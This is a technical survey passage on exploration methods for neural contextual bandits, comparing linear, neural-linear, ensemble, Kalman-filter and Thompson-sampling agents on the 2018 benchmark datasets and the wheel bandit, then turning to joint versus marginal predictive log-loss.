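|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 attributes | Eat or refuse | 50,000 |
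| Statlog | 9 readings from a space shuttle | 7 states of its radiators | 43,500 |
| Covertype | 54 features of a patch of forest | 7 types of tree cover | 150,000 |
| Financial | One day's price changes for 21 stocks | 8 portfolios | 3,713 |
| Jester | A user's ratings of 32 jokes | 8 other jokes | 19,181 |
| Adult | 94 personal details | 14 occupations | 45,222 |
| Census | 389 personal details | 9 occupations | 250,000 |
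| Song | 90 audio features | 10 periods of release | 250,000 |

Every neural agent used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and tried every action three times before choosing for itself. The researchers shuffled the contexts and repeated each run 50 times. They reported regret as a percentage of the random agent's, so 100 is no better than chance and 0 is perfect. A score of 0 is usually out of reach because, in most of the datasets, the label fixes the reward, and regret includes errors that no model could avoid, such as when two people with the same census answers have different jobs.

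The researchers tested most methods in three versions: one with settings they guessed would be reasonable, one with the settings that an automatic search found worked best on Mushroom, and one with those that worked best on Statlog. The table gives each version's mean rank among 53 agents across the benchmark's problems (lower is better), then the untuned version's scores on three datasets.

| Method | Rank, untuned | Rank, tuned on Mushroom | Rank, tuned on Statlog | Mushroom | Covertype | Financial |
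|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear posterior | 13.9 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 2.4 | 34.0 | 5.7 |
| Neural-linear | 22.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 2.2 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 22.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 5.6 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.2 | 5.0 | 27.4 | 12.4 |
| Parameter noise | 27.4 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 2.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| Greedy network | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 | 6.7 | 27.7 | 12.7 |
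| MC dropout | 30.5 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 5.6 | 30.7 | 17.6 |
| Gaussian process | 31.8 | – | – | 11.5 | 46.3 | 3.2 |
| Constant-rate SGD | 36.9 | 29.9 | 35.1 | 26.4 | 22.5 | 88.2 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 39.8 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 3.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 |

#### Linear models against networks

The exact linear posterior had the best mean rank of all 53 agents, and some linear agent had the lowest regret on six of the eight datasets. Only Statlog and Covertype clearly needed a network. On Statlog, the best neural-linear agent had a regret of 0.5, compared with 6.8 for the best linear agent.

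On Covertype, the exact linear posterior's regret was 34.0% of the random agent's over the whole run and 33.2% over the last 500 rounds. Almost all of its regret therefore comes from errors that a linear model makes however much it has learned, which better exploration could not remove. The untuned bootstrap's regret was 26.2% of the random agent's over the whole run and 22.5% over the last 500 rounds.

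The bootstrap and dropout did well among the neural methods on some of these harder problems. On Covertype, a bootstrap tuned on Statlog scored 25.5 and dropout tuned on Statlog scored 26.4, both better than every neural-linear and greedy network. Constant-rate SGD, which relies only on mini-batch noise, did better still at 21.6, but it was one of the worst methods on Financial, where its three versions scored between 46 and 88.

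Correlations between weights mattered here, as they did in the linear bandit. When the noise variance was estimated from the data, the linear agent with a diagonal precision matrix had a mean rank of 14.3, close to the exact posterior's 13.9. The agent with a diagonal covariance matrix had a mean rank of 33.1 and scored 86.8 on Mushroom, worse than refusing every mushroom.

Mean rank has a weakness as a summary because it depends on which other agents are compared. Linear agents made up 21 of the 53 entries, and many were nearly identical. On Song, the best neural agent scored 90.6 and the exact linear posterior 86.1, but this modest difference put the neural agent behind 15 linear agents.

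#### Gaussian processes with little data

The Gaussian process beat every neural method on Financial, the smallest dataset, scoring 3.2 against 7.7 for the best neural agent (lower is better). It stopped adding data after 1,000 observations, which is more than a quarter of the rounds on Financial but less than 1% of those on Covertype, where it scored 46.3.

Even on Financial, five linear agents did better than the Gaussian process, the best with a score of 1.8. The portfolios are linear combinations of the stock prices in the context, so a linear model has exactly the right form.

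#### Computing time

The researchers also compared each agent's running time with that of the greedy network. Neural-linear took 1.4 to 2.4 times as long, depending on the dataset, and a bootstrap of ten networks took about ten times as long. The Gaussian process took 18 to 82 times as long, and Bayes by Backprop up to 46 times.

On these problems, a bootstrap ensemble of ten networks performed about as well as one of two or three, so most of its computation was unnecessary. The automatic search chose two networks when tuning on Mushroom and three when tuning on Statlog. These small ensembles had mean ranks of 22.6 and 22.9, compared with 22.4 for ten networks.

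### What tuning changed

Tuning on Mushroom moved dropout from a mean rank of 30.5 to 20.3, the largest improvement of any neural method. According to Riquelme and colleagues' appendix, both versions used the same dropout setting, 0.8, and the same underlying network. Only the training schedule changed, to 50 mini-batches every 50 rounds, so the gain of about ten places had nothing to do with how dropout represents uncertainty. The tuned version also took about a third of the untuned version's time on Mushroom.

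The improvement carried over to other datasets, including Financial, where the score fell from 17.6 to 10.2. But the exact linear posterior ranked worse after tuning on either dataset, so settings that suit one problem can hurt on others. The tuned versions' mean ranks include the dataset they were tuned on, where they had an advantage. The untuned versions are closer to practice, but their results depend on how well the researchers guessed the settings.

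Dropout's results are also ambiguous because the agents used dropout both in training and in acting, and the benchmark has no agent that trained with dropout and then acted greedily with it turned off. Dropout reduces overfitting, which by itself should lower regret on problems where most regret comes from prediction error. Riquelme and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate this effect from any benefit of exploration. The results for parameter noise are similarly ambiguous because its network had layer normalisation, which the appendix lists for no other method.

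Later papers differ widely in how they tune the methods they compare. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* searched a grid of settings for each method and reported the best result. In its synthetic tests, the grid had up to 108 combinations for NeuralUCB's fixed-gradient variant and four for epsilon-greedy. Even if all the settings were equally good, the lowest of 108 noisy regret estimates would be about 2.5 standard errors below the mean, and the lowest of four about one.

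*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) took the opposite approach, fixing the settings beforehand and counting each method's statistically significant wins and losses on held-out datasets. At least 119 of these datasets had 1,000 or more examples. This approach requires more experiments, but no method can benefit from tuning its settings on the datasets used for the comparison.

### How little exploration these problems need

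Riquelme and colleagues included greedy linear agents, which always took the action with the highest predicted reward instead of exploring. These agents beat the exact linear posterior on four of the eight datasets: Financial, Jester, Census and Song. On Census and Song, a greedy linear agent had the lowest regret of all 53 agents.

The trade-off is clearest on the Financial dataset. Thompson sampling with the exact posterior scored 5.7 overall and the greedy linear agent 2.2 (lower is better). In the last 500 rounds, the exact posterior did better, scoring 0.2 against the greedy agent's 0.5. Exploration produced a better final policy, but 3,713 rounds were too few to make up for the reward lost while exploring.

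Mushroom is the clearest exception. The greedy linear agent scored 14.3 there, and choosing at random 1% of the time cut this to 3.4. Three versions of black-box α-divergence minimisation scored about 54, which is what an agent gets by almost never eating. Statlog has a similar trap, since one state is correct nearly 80% of the time and an agent that always guesses it scores about 25. Bayes by Backprop tuned on Mushroom scored 25.29 with a standard error of 0.00 across 50 runs, so it almost certainly guessed that state every time.

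Riquelme and colleagues also repeated the comparison with networks that had a single linear layer, which gave all agents the same model and removed differences in learned features. On Mushroom, which has a trap, the exact posterior had a much lower total regret, about 5,300. Bootstraps had between 15,200 and 30,400 and dropout had between 24,100 and 30,500, no better than a greedy network of the same form. On Financial, which is a short problem, the exact posterior had a higher regret, 267, compared with about 110 each for the greedy network and the ten-member bootstrap.

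*New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits* (2018) reached a similar result on Covertype and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of exploration method. Neural networks earned much more reward per step than linear models. Two forms of bootstrapping performed about equally well, and both were slightly worse than an epsilon-greedy agent with a tuned schedule that explored with probability 50/(50 + t) in round t.

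### Neural-linear agents that forget

Neural-linear was the most consistent neural method in the 2018 benchmark, but it has to keep every past context to refit its regressions after each retraining. On Covertype, with retraining every 20 rounds, the refitting takes about 560 million passes through the network over the full run. Riquelme and colleagues decided against a limited buffer after seeing signs of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from data it no longer has.

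Retraining can inflate the uncertainty when the buffer holds only recent observations. Suppose an arm has one feature, the noise variance is 1, and the agent has pulled the arm 100 times in a context where the feature was 1. Leaving out the prior, the precision is 100 and the variance of the estimate in that context is 0.01. Retraining then changes the feature from 1 to 2. With all 100 observations, the new precision is 100 × 2² = 400 and the variance is still 2²/400 = 0.01. With only the last ten, the precision is 40 and the variance rises to 0.1, so the agent starts exploring an arm it already knew well.

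Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, proposed a repair called likelihood matching. Before retraining, the agent records the variance of its estimate for each context still in the buffer. Afterwards it looks for a prior precision matrix Φ₀ that gives the same variances with the new features:

φ_newᵀ Φ₀⁻¹ φ_new = φ_oldᵀ Φ_old⁻¹ φ_old

In the example, this requires 4/Φ₀ = 0.01, so Φ₀ = 400, which is correct even though 90 of the observations are gone. The agent uses the network's current output weights as the prior mean, since they reflect all the data the network has trained on. It then updates this prior with the buffered observations.

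With many features, the equation does not determine the whole matrix. A layer of 100 units has a symmetric matrix with 5,050 distinct entries, but a buffer of a few hundred contexts split among seven arms gives far fewer equations. The variances then match on the buffered contexts but could be wrong elsewhere. Zahavy and Mannor prove that the match can be exact, but only if the rewards are linear in every version of the features and the relevant matrices are invertible. They say these conditions may be unrealistic.

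Their method solves an optimisation problem over matrices after each round of training. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, replaced this problem with a few gradient steps, each followed by a projection that keeps the matrix a valid covariance. The network and the prior can then change a little in every round. The resulting algorithm, LiM2, performed about as well as neural-linear with unlimited memory on various datasets.

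LiM2's published pseudocode has an error, however. The matrix that it converts into a prior already includes the buffered observations, and the algorithm then adds them again. With one feature and a full buffer of 100 observations, the precision would grow by about 100 per round instead of 1, so the agent would become confident much too quickly. On datasets that need little exploration, this error could easily go unnoticed or even help.

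### Kalman filters over the weights

Likelihood matching still keeps a buffer. A Kalman filter needs none, because it stores everything it has learned in a Gaussian distribution over the weights and updates that distribution after each reward. The extended Kalman filter applies this to a network by treating it as linear around the current mean weights. If the mean is μ, the covariance is Σ, the predicted reward is f and its gradient with respect to the weights is g, then a reward r with noise variance σ² changes them as follows:

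s = gᵀΣg + σ²

k = Σg/s

μ ← μ + k(r − f)

Σ ← Σ − s·kkᵀ

Suppose two weights have covariance I, the gradient is (1, 0), σ² is 1 and the reward is 1 higher than predicted. Then s is 2 and k is (0.5, 0). The first weight rises by 0.5 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.5, while the second weight and its variance do not change. For a linear model, the update is exactly Bayesian linear regression, one observation at a time. For a network, each update linearises the model at the current weights and later updates never redo that linearisation, so early errors persist.

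The covariance matrix of the weights is too large for most networks. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 50 units has 39,760 weights, so its matrix has 1.6 billion entries. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* tracks uncertainty only within a subspace of a few hundred dimensions. The agent pulls each arm 20 times, trains the network on the results and records how the weights move during training. It then keeps the main directions of movement and runs the filter on the network's position along them. With 470 directions, the covariance matrix has 220,900 entries, but the agent must also store the directions, which take 18.7 million numbers.

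The paper compared this filter with ten other methods on Adult, Covertype and Statlog over 5,000 rounds, repeating each run ten times. All methods did about equally well on Adult. On Covertype, only the subspace filter with a full covariance matrix beat a linear agent. On Statlog it matched LiM2 and was much faster, and neural-linear did worse when its memory was limited. In 2018, by contrast, every neural-linear agent beat every linear one on Covertype. Those runs lasted 150,000 rounds, 30 times as long, which gave the networks time to learn features that a linear model lacks.

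Most of the differences were within the error bars, and the paper concludes that the 2018 benchmark is too simple to measure differences between neural bandit methods reliably. The paper's harder tests gave clearer results. On MNIST, the subspace filter beat neural-linear with unlimited memory for each of three network designs. On a simulated film recommender with 20 films, the subspace filter performed best by a wide margin, followed by the linear agent and then neural-linear.

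The recommender result is surprising because the linear agent lost even though the reward is exactly linear in the context. The simulator describes each user by 20 numbers from a factorisation of a 20-column ratings matrix, and this factorisation reproduces the ratings without error. One likely reason for the loss is that the linear agent learns each film separately, with 400 weights to estimate from 5,000 ratings, whereas the network shares what it learns among the films.

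Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks*, keep all the weights but store the precision matrix as a diagonal plus WWᵀ, where W has only a few columns. Each observation adds its gradient to W as a new column. The algorithm then compresses W to its original width and moves what it dropped into the diagonal. For a network of 648,010 weights and a W with ten columns, this takes about 7 million numbers, compared with 420 billion for the full matrix. In their image-classification tests, using more than about ten columns gave little further improvement.

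Their bandit experiment separates exploration from learning better than most. On MNIST, over 8,000 rounds, Thompson sampling with the filter earned more than epsilon-greedy with the same filter, which earned more than epsilon-greedy with ordinary gradient descent. The first two agents learned with the same filter, so the difference between them must come from how they chose actions. But the epsilon-greedy agents chose at random 10% of the time throughout, which loses at least 720 rewards even with a perfect network. A declining exploration rate would have made a stronger baseline.

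### Neural Thompson Sampling and Feel-Good Thompson Sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested Neural Thompson Sampling, which uses the gradients of the whole network as features, on Adult, Covertype, Magic Telescope, Mushroom, Statlog (also called Shuttle) and MNIST. Their network has one output, so they copy the context into a different block of a longer input for each action and fill the rest with zeros. Covertype's 54 features and seven classes become an input of 378 numbers. To save time, they inverted only the diagonal of the precision matrix, so the experiments tested an approximation of the agent in their regret proof. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* ran the original code and found that Neural Thompson Sampling did not beat the linear agent on Covertype.

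Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, tested the opposite worry, that Thompson sampling explores too little. Feel-Good Thompson Sampling multiplies the posterior by a bonus that favours models predicting high rewards. The loss for each observation becomes

η(f(x) − r)² − λ·min(b, f(x))

where η sets the weight of the data, λ the size of the bonus and b a cap on it. In linear bandits with an exact posterior, this improves the proven regret from d^(3/2)√T to d√T. The bonus grows with every round, just as the data term does, so it does not fade as evidence accumulates.

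Anand and Liaw first tried the bonus on a linear bandit with 20 weights over 10,000 rounds, drawing samples by Langevin dynamics. Without a bonus, the regret averaged 63. A bonus of λ = 0.1 reduced it to 51, but λ = 0.5 raised it to 236 and λ = 1 to 613. Exact Thompson sampling had a regret of 115, so this is another case where an approximation beat the exact posterior.

They then ran neural agents on the same six datasets as Zhang and colleagues, with 100 training steps per round and five repetitions. The table shows the regret in the last 500 rounds.

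| Dataset | Langevin | Feel-Good | Smoothed Feel-Good | Epsilon-greedy | NeuralUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 122 | 177 | 221 | 118 | 114 |
| Covertype | 232 | 223 | 246 | 112 | 121 |
| Magic Telescope | 89 | 91 | 83 | 86 | 92 |
| Mushroom | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Shuttle | 3.6 | 3.0 | 13 | 2.8 | 111 |
| MNIST | 38 | 99 | 43 | 32 | 34 |

The epsilon-greedy network had the lowest final regret on three of the six datasets. Its leads on Shuttle and MNIST were smaller than the variation between runs. It was far ahead of the Langevin agents only on Covertype, where its final regret was about half theirs and its cumulative regret was 4,629, against 7,594 for plain Langevin sampling. Epsilon-greedy also had the lowest cumulative regret on Magic Telescope and Mushroom, while plain Langevin sampling had the lowest on Shuttle and MNIST, and NeuralUCB had the lowest on Adult.

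The Feel-Good bonus rarely helped the networks and made some runs collapse. On Adult it raised the average cumulative regret from 2,457 to 3,505, with a standard deviation of 2,258 across runs. Anand and Liaw suggest that the noise of mini-batch training already provides enough exploration, so extra optimism only pushes the agent towards models that fit worse.

Their Mushroom bandit also differs from the 2018 version. It gives a reward of 1 for naming the right class and 0 otherwise, so it lacks the safe but uninformative option that made exploration worthwhile. Adult is an even weaker test. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn less than $50,000 a year, so always guessing that would give a cumulative regret of about 2,400 over 10,000 rounds. None of the five agents did better.

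## The wheel bandit, a test with rare large rewards

Most bandits built from datasets need little exploration, so an agent that predicts well scores well even if its posterior is poor. Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit to require a lot of exploration. Its rewards are easy to exploit once the agent has found them, and a single parameter, δ, sets how hard they are to find.

### The task

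Each context is a random point in a disk of radius 1, and the agent chooses among five arms. Arm 1 is safe, with an average reward of 1.2 everywhere. Each of the other four arms corresponds to a different quadrant of the disk. Its average reward is 50 if the context lies in that quadrant and more than δ from the centre, and 1.0 otherwise. The noise in each reward has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

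A fraction 1 − δ² of contexts, or 9.75% at δ = 0.95, fall in the outer ring. Pulling arm 2 in a random context returns 50 about 2.4% of the time, so the agent needs 41 such pulls on average to see its first 50. Each pull gives up only 0.2 in reward, or about 8 in total, whereas taking the safe arm in a single ring context gives up 48.8. Exploration loses little reward, but it is hard for the agent to keep trying an arm that has returned 1.0 dozens of times in a row.

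### What a stuck agent scores

Scores are again percentages of the random agent's regret. The random agent loses 0.16 per round on average inside the ring's inner edge and 39.16 in the ring itself. An agent that always takes the safe arm loses nothing in the interior and 48.8 in the ring, so its score is

100 × 48.8(1 − δ²) / (0.16δ² + 39.16(1 − δ²))

The table also gives the score of a simple rule that always takes the arm for the context's quadrant. This rule loses 0.2 in the interior and nothing in the ring.

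| δ | Contexts in the ring | Average pulls of an arm before a first 50 | Always the safe arm | Always the quadrant's arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 5 | 124 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 8 | 124 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 21 | 122 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 41 | 120 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.99% | 201 | 104 | 21 |

An agent stuck on the safe arm does worse than random choice, because random choice picks the right arm in a fifth of the ring contexts. At δ = 0.99 the two score almost the same, so a method that scores 104 there has failed as completely as one that scores 120 at δ = 0.95.

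### The 2018 results

Riquelme and colleagues ran each agent 50 times at each δ. The settings are the untuned ones unless the table says otherwise.

| Agent | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear posterior | 1.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 57.9 |
| Neural-linear | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 52.6 |
| Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring | 7.6 | 19.3 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| Linear, 5% random choices | 7.9 | 19.4 | 33.1 | 74.2 |
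| Parameter noise, tuned on Mushroom | 1.5 | 18.0 | 38.9 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian process | 3.5 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 96.2 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 5.9 | 90.6 | 102.6 | 101.8 |
| Greedy network | 25.1 | 89.9 | 104.7 | 104.2 |
| MC dropout | 43.8 | 101.1 | 108.2 | 104.3 |
| Parameter noise | 22.4 | 94.6 | 110.1 | 103.2 |
| Constant-rate SGD | 22.2 | 86.0 | 111.4 | 104.3 |
| Always the safe arm (calculated) | 124 | 122 | 120 | 104 |

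Every agent began by pulling each arm three times. At δ = 0.95, those three pulls have a 7.1% chance of finding a given arm's reward of 50. An agent that learned perfectly from these initial pulls and then never explored again would score about 111. Dropout, parameter noise, the greedy network and the ten-network bootstrap scored between 102.6 and 110.1, so they hardly explored beyond the initial pulls. A linear agent that chose at random 5% of the time, without estimating uncertainty, beat all four by a wide margin.

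The ranking also reverses some results from real datasets. Constant-rate SGD had the lowest regret on Covertype but usually got stuck on the wheel. Fisher scoring, which adds extra noise to the training steps, did far better and beat neural-linear at δ = 0.99. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the added noise made it explore more.

#### Ensembles, dropout and parameter noise

At δ = 0.95, there is a 74% chance that none of the 12 forced pulls of the risky arms gives the reward of 50. When this happens, all ten networks of the bootstrap train on the same observations, with rewards of 1.2 from the safe arm and 1.0 from the others, and almost no noise. The networks all learn that the safe arm is better by 0.2, so the agent chooses it whichever network it draws. Resampling would not help, as with the advertisement that 20 viewers ignored, because a resample can contain only rewards that were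 observed. The 2018 benchmark did not include prior functions.

Finding a large reward once may not be enough. Riquelme and colleagues point out that networks can take some time to react to an unusual reward, whereas a linear model updates immediately and exactly.

Dropout varies its predictions, but the five arms share both hidden layers, so a mask that lowers the prediction for the safe arm tends to lower the others too. This probably explains why the ranking of the arms so often stayed the same. Dropout did worse than the greedy network at δ = 0.5, where the ring covers three quarters of the disk.

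The performance of parameter noise depends on its settings. The untuned agent started with a noise scale and a target level of randomness of 0.01 each. The version tuned on Mushroom started at 2.6 with a target of 1.5, which cut its score at δ = 0.95 from 110.1 to 38.9. Tuning also helped dropout and the bootstrap, whose versions tuned on Mushroom scored about 63. But the greedy network also improved, from 104.7 to 74.3, with half as much training and a faster decay of its learning rate. Part of the gain therefore came from how the networks trained rather than from their posteriors.

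The Gaussian process failed for another reason. It stopped adding data after 1,000 observations, so it could never learn about an arm's reward of 50 if it had not seen it by then. At δ = 0.95, its score over the last 500 rounds was 66.5, almost the same as its score over the whole run.

#### Why a linear model is enough

A linear model cannot represent a ring, yet the exact linear posterior did as well as neural-linear. The reason is that the quadrant matters far more than the ring. At δ = 0.95, the best linear fit to arm 2's average reward over the whole disk is

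2.2 + 3.0(x₁ + x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the context and arm 2's quadrant is the one where both are positive. The other risky arms have the same formula with one or both signs flipped. In any context, the arm of the context's own quadrant has the highest prediction of the four, and that prediction is at least 2.2, well above the safe arm's 1.2. A linear agent that has found all four large rewards therefore takes the quadrant's arm everywhere. It is wrong throughout the interior, but being wrong there costs only 0.2.

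The scores over the last 500 rounds fit this account. At δ = 0.95, the exact linear posterior scored 4.5 and neural-linear 5.4, while the quadrant rule would score 4.6. At δ = 0.9, the exact linear posterior scored 3.5 and neural-linear 2.2, while the rule would score 2.1. There is little sign that the network had learned where the ring begins, or that learning it would have helped much. The wheel is a good test of exploration, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a method can learn useful features.

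### The role of the assumed noise

The exact linear posterior is correct only if rewards are linear and the noise level matches the one the agent assumes, and neither condition holds on the wheel. The true noise variance is 0.0001. With that value, a linear agent would estimate arm 2's reward with a standard deviation of about 0.01 after a few pulls. It would then predict a reward of 1.0 from arm 2 everywhere, because a linear model can't allow for a ring it hasn't sampled, and it would stop trying the arm. The agents in the 2018 benchmark kept exploring because they assumed far more noise than there was.

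The settings varied enough to show the effect. The table lists a fixed noise variance for the linear agent and the prior mean of the noise variance for neural-linear, which estimates it.

| Agent and tuning | Assumed noise variance | Prior variance of each weight | Score at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untuned | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| Linear, tuned on Mushroom | 2.0 | 0.18 | 13.7 |
| Linear, tuned on Statlog | 0.037 | 0.001 | 81.4 |
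| Neural-linear, untuned | 1.5 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Neural-linear, tuned on Mushroom | 2.7 | 0.12 | 9.6 |
| Neural-linear, tuned on Statlog | 0.027 | 0.018 | 36.0 |

All three linear rows use the same posterior formula, but their regret differs by a factor of eight. The Statlog settings come closest to the wheel's true noise level but did worst, partly because of their narrow priors on the weights.

Exploring too much also does little harm on the wheel, because an extra pull of a risky arm lowers the expected reward by 0.2. The linear agent with a diagonal covariance matrix and fixed noise did badly on many of the real datasets, but on the wheel it had the lowest regret of all the agents at both δ = 0.95 (9.0) and δ = 0.99 (37.8). Its lead over the next best agent was within the margin of error. Contexts on the wheel have only two coordinates, so the diagonal matrix ignores little correlation.

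### Laplace approximations with more variance

Raha and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on the wheel with their two rules for choosing a sub-network. They report improvements over baselines that choose weights by the diagonal of the Hessian or by their place in the network, such as the last layer. This agrees with their theorem, since a better-chosen sub-network leaves out less of the variance.

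Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues restore variance to the last layer. In their tests, which included contextual bandits, this gave better calibration and uncertainty estimates than a plain last layer. The effect of the correction fades as data accumulate, so in a bandit it matters mainly early on, when the agent is deciding whether to give up on an arm.

Methods with wider posteriors tend to have lower regret on the wheel, so low regret there is weak evidence that a method's extra variance is in the right places. In the 2018 results, neural-linear's score at δ = 0.95 ranged from 9.6 to 36.0 when only its priors and training settings changed. The natural control would be a plain Bayesian last layer with its noise and prior variance tuned as carefully as the new method.

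### A comparison in which neural-linear came last

Vashishtha tested the Dirichlet-process network on a version of the wheel with δ = 0.9. The safe arm gave a reward of 1.0, and each risky arm gave 50 in its part of the ring and 0 elsewhere, with no noise. Each agent ran for 1,500 rounds on each of five random seeds. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 12,300, and always choosing the safe arm about 14,000.

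| Agent | Regret after 1,500 rounds | Standard error | Share of random choice's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet-process network | 2,803 | 190 | 23% |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with prior functions | 4,309 | 829 | 35% |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 6,895 | 1,515 | 56% |
| Ensemble without prior functions | 7,990 | 1,690 | 65% |
| Neural-linear | 9,592 | 866 | 78% |

Both leading agents have a source of disagreement that does not depend on the rewards seen so far, which fits the explanation of why the 2018 bootstrap got stuck. Neural-linear's result is surprising because its regret at the same δ in 2018 was 4.3% of random choice's.

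With five seeds, the lower half of the ranking is uncertain. Neural-linear's gap to the plain ensemble is smaller than the standard error of the difference, and its gap to epsilon-greedy is about one and a half standard errors. But neural-linear is clearly behind the two leaders. The difference from the 2018 result is far too large to be chance, so something in the set-up must explain it.

Riquelme and colleagues do not state how many rounds their wheel runs lasted, but the length can be estimated from another agent's scores. At δ = 0.9, a linear agent that chooses at random 1% of the time finds a given arm's reward of 50 about once in 10,500 rounds. If the run lasted 20,000 rounds, the agent's regret should be about 47 over the whole run and 16 over the last 500 rounds, close to the reported 46.1 and 16.1. A short run gives an agent less time to make up for the reward it loses while learning,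 so neural-linear should look worse after 1,500 rounds than after 20,000.

This accounts for only part of the gap. Neural-linear's 2018 score amounts to a total regret of about 6,500 over 20,000 rounds. Its regret per round was 0.165 at the end of the run, so unless it had been lower earlier, the last 18,500 rounds added at least 3,050. That leaves at most about 3,500 for the first 1,500 rounds, which would have put neural-linear between the two leaders in the 2026 test.

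Vashishtha does not describe any forced initial pulls of each arm. In the 2018 study, three forced pulls of each risky arm together gave a 44% chance of finding at least one reward of 50 at δ = 0.9. But the greedy linear agent had the same forced pulls and scored 108.9, so those pulls cannot explain why neural-linear did well.

In the interior, a risky arm earns 1.0 less than the safe arm in the new version and 0.2 less in the old one. Suppose the agent knows the safe arm's reward exactly and its estimate for a risky arm has a standard deviation of 0.5. Thompson sampling then ranks that arm above the safe one 34% of the time in the old version but only 2.3% of the time in the new one, about fifteen times less often.

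Vashishtha gives no settings for the neural-linear baseline. When rewards have no noise, an agent that assumes little noise becomes certain within a few pulls, and one that estimates the noise lowers its estimate as the zeros accumulate. The 2018 agent's score at δ = 0.9 rose from 4.3 to 21.9 with the Statlog settings, so a poor choice of noise model or prior could produce much of the difference.

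The Dirichlet-process network had a prior that suited the problem. It trained on 20 synthetic observations at random contexts and arms, with rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5. As a result, it initially predicted that an untried arm would give about the same reward as the safe one, although in the interior an untried arm gives none. Vashishtha calls this prior optimistic. A neural-linear agent with the usual prior mean of zero initially predicts lower rewards for the risky arms than for the safe arm, so the comparison is partly between two priors.

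Vashishtha's bandit network had three hidden layers of 64 units, while the 2018 networks had two of 100. He argues that neural-linear fails because the network, trained mostly on unrewarded data, maps unfamiliar inputs to features near zero, where the regression has almost no variance. On the wheel, contexts arrive at random, so the training data includes inputs from the ring and they are not unfamiliar. But until the first reward of 50 appears, one constant per arm fits all the rewards, so training does not push the network to separate the ring from the interior. The 2018 networks had the same problem, yet neural-linear still explored.

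Vashishtha also objects that the regression accumulates features from outdated versions of the network. The 2018 agent avoided this by refitting its regressions after every retraining, but Vashishtha does not say whether the wheel baseline did the same.

Of these differences, the reward gap and the unspecified noise and prior settings seem the most likely causes, since both directly reduce how often the agent tries a risky arm. Running the 2018 neural-linear agent, with its noise prior unchanged, on the 2026 version of the task would separate their effects from those of the other differences.

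## Random-network bandits and the test of joint predictions

In the wheel bandit, many agents predicted the rewards they had seen almost perfectly and still never found the large ones. Whether better prediction leads to better decisions depends partly on which predictions the test scores. Since 2021 a team at DeepMind, including Ian Osband, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy, has argued that tests should score predictions of several outcomes together, rather than one at a time as they usually do. The team supported this with theorems, a benchmark and a bandit whose rewards come from a random neural network.

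### Two kinds of log-loss

A marginal prediction gives a probability for the outcome y at a single input x. Its usual score is the log-loss, where lower is better:

marginal loss = −E[ln P̂(y | x)]

A joint prediction gives a probability for every combination of outcomes at τ inputs, and its score has the same form:

joint loss = −E[ln P̂(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ)]

An ordinary network can only multiply its marginal predictions together, which treats the outcomes as independent. An ensemble, a dropout network or an epinet can do more, because it has many versions of the network, indexed by z. It multiplies the probabilities within each version and then averages over versions:

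P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = E_z[ P(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × P(y_τ | x_τ, z) ]

If the versions disagree about an input, this formula makes repeated outcomes there tend to match, as they should when the uncertainty is epistemic.

Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, explain why this matters to an agent that learns. By the chain rule, the joint loss is a sum of one-step losses, in which the model predicts y₁, updates on it by Bayes' rule, predicts y₂, and so on. The joint loss therefore measures how well a model predicts while it learns, whereas the marginal loss measures how well it predicts without updating. They conclude that neither loss is always the better score.

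In the earlier two-arm example, the approximation that was too confident about arm B loses only about 0.01 in log-likelihood when predicting B's next reward. It loses 0.37 when predicting B's next ten rewards jointly, but only 0.1 in total when predicting them separately.

### One unknown action among a thousand

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which perfect marginal predictions are useless for choosing an action. A bandit has K actions. All but one are known to pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The last action always pays the same amount, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The correct marginal prediction for every action is 0.5, but the joint prediction for two pulls of the last action differs from the joint prediction for two pulls of any other action.

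| Two pulls of | Pays 1, 1 | Pays 1, 0 | Pays 0, 1 | Pays 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known action | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The unknown action | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A model that multiplies marginals assigns the unknown action the first row instead of the second. Its loss on one pull is ln 2, or 0.69, which is the best possible. On ten pulls its loss is 6.9, while the loss of the correct joint prediction is still 0.69.

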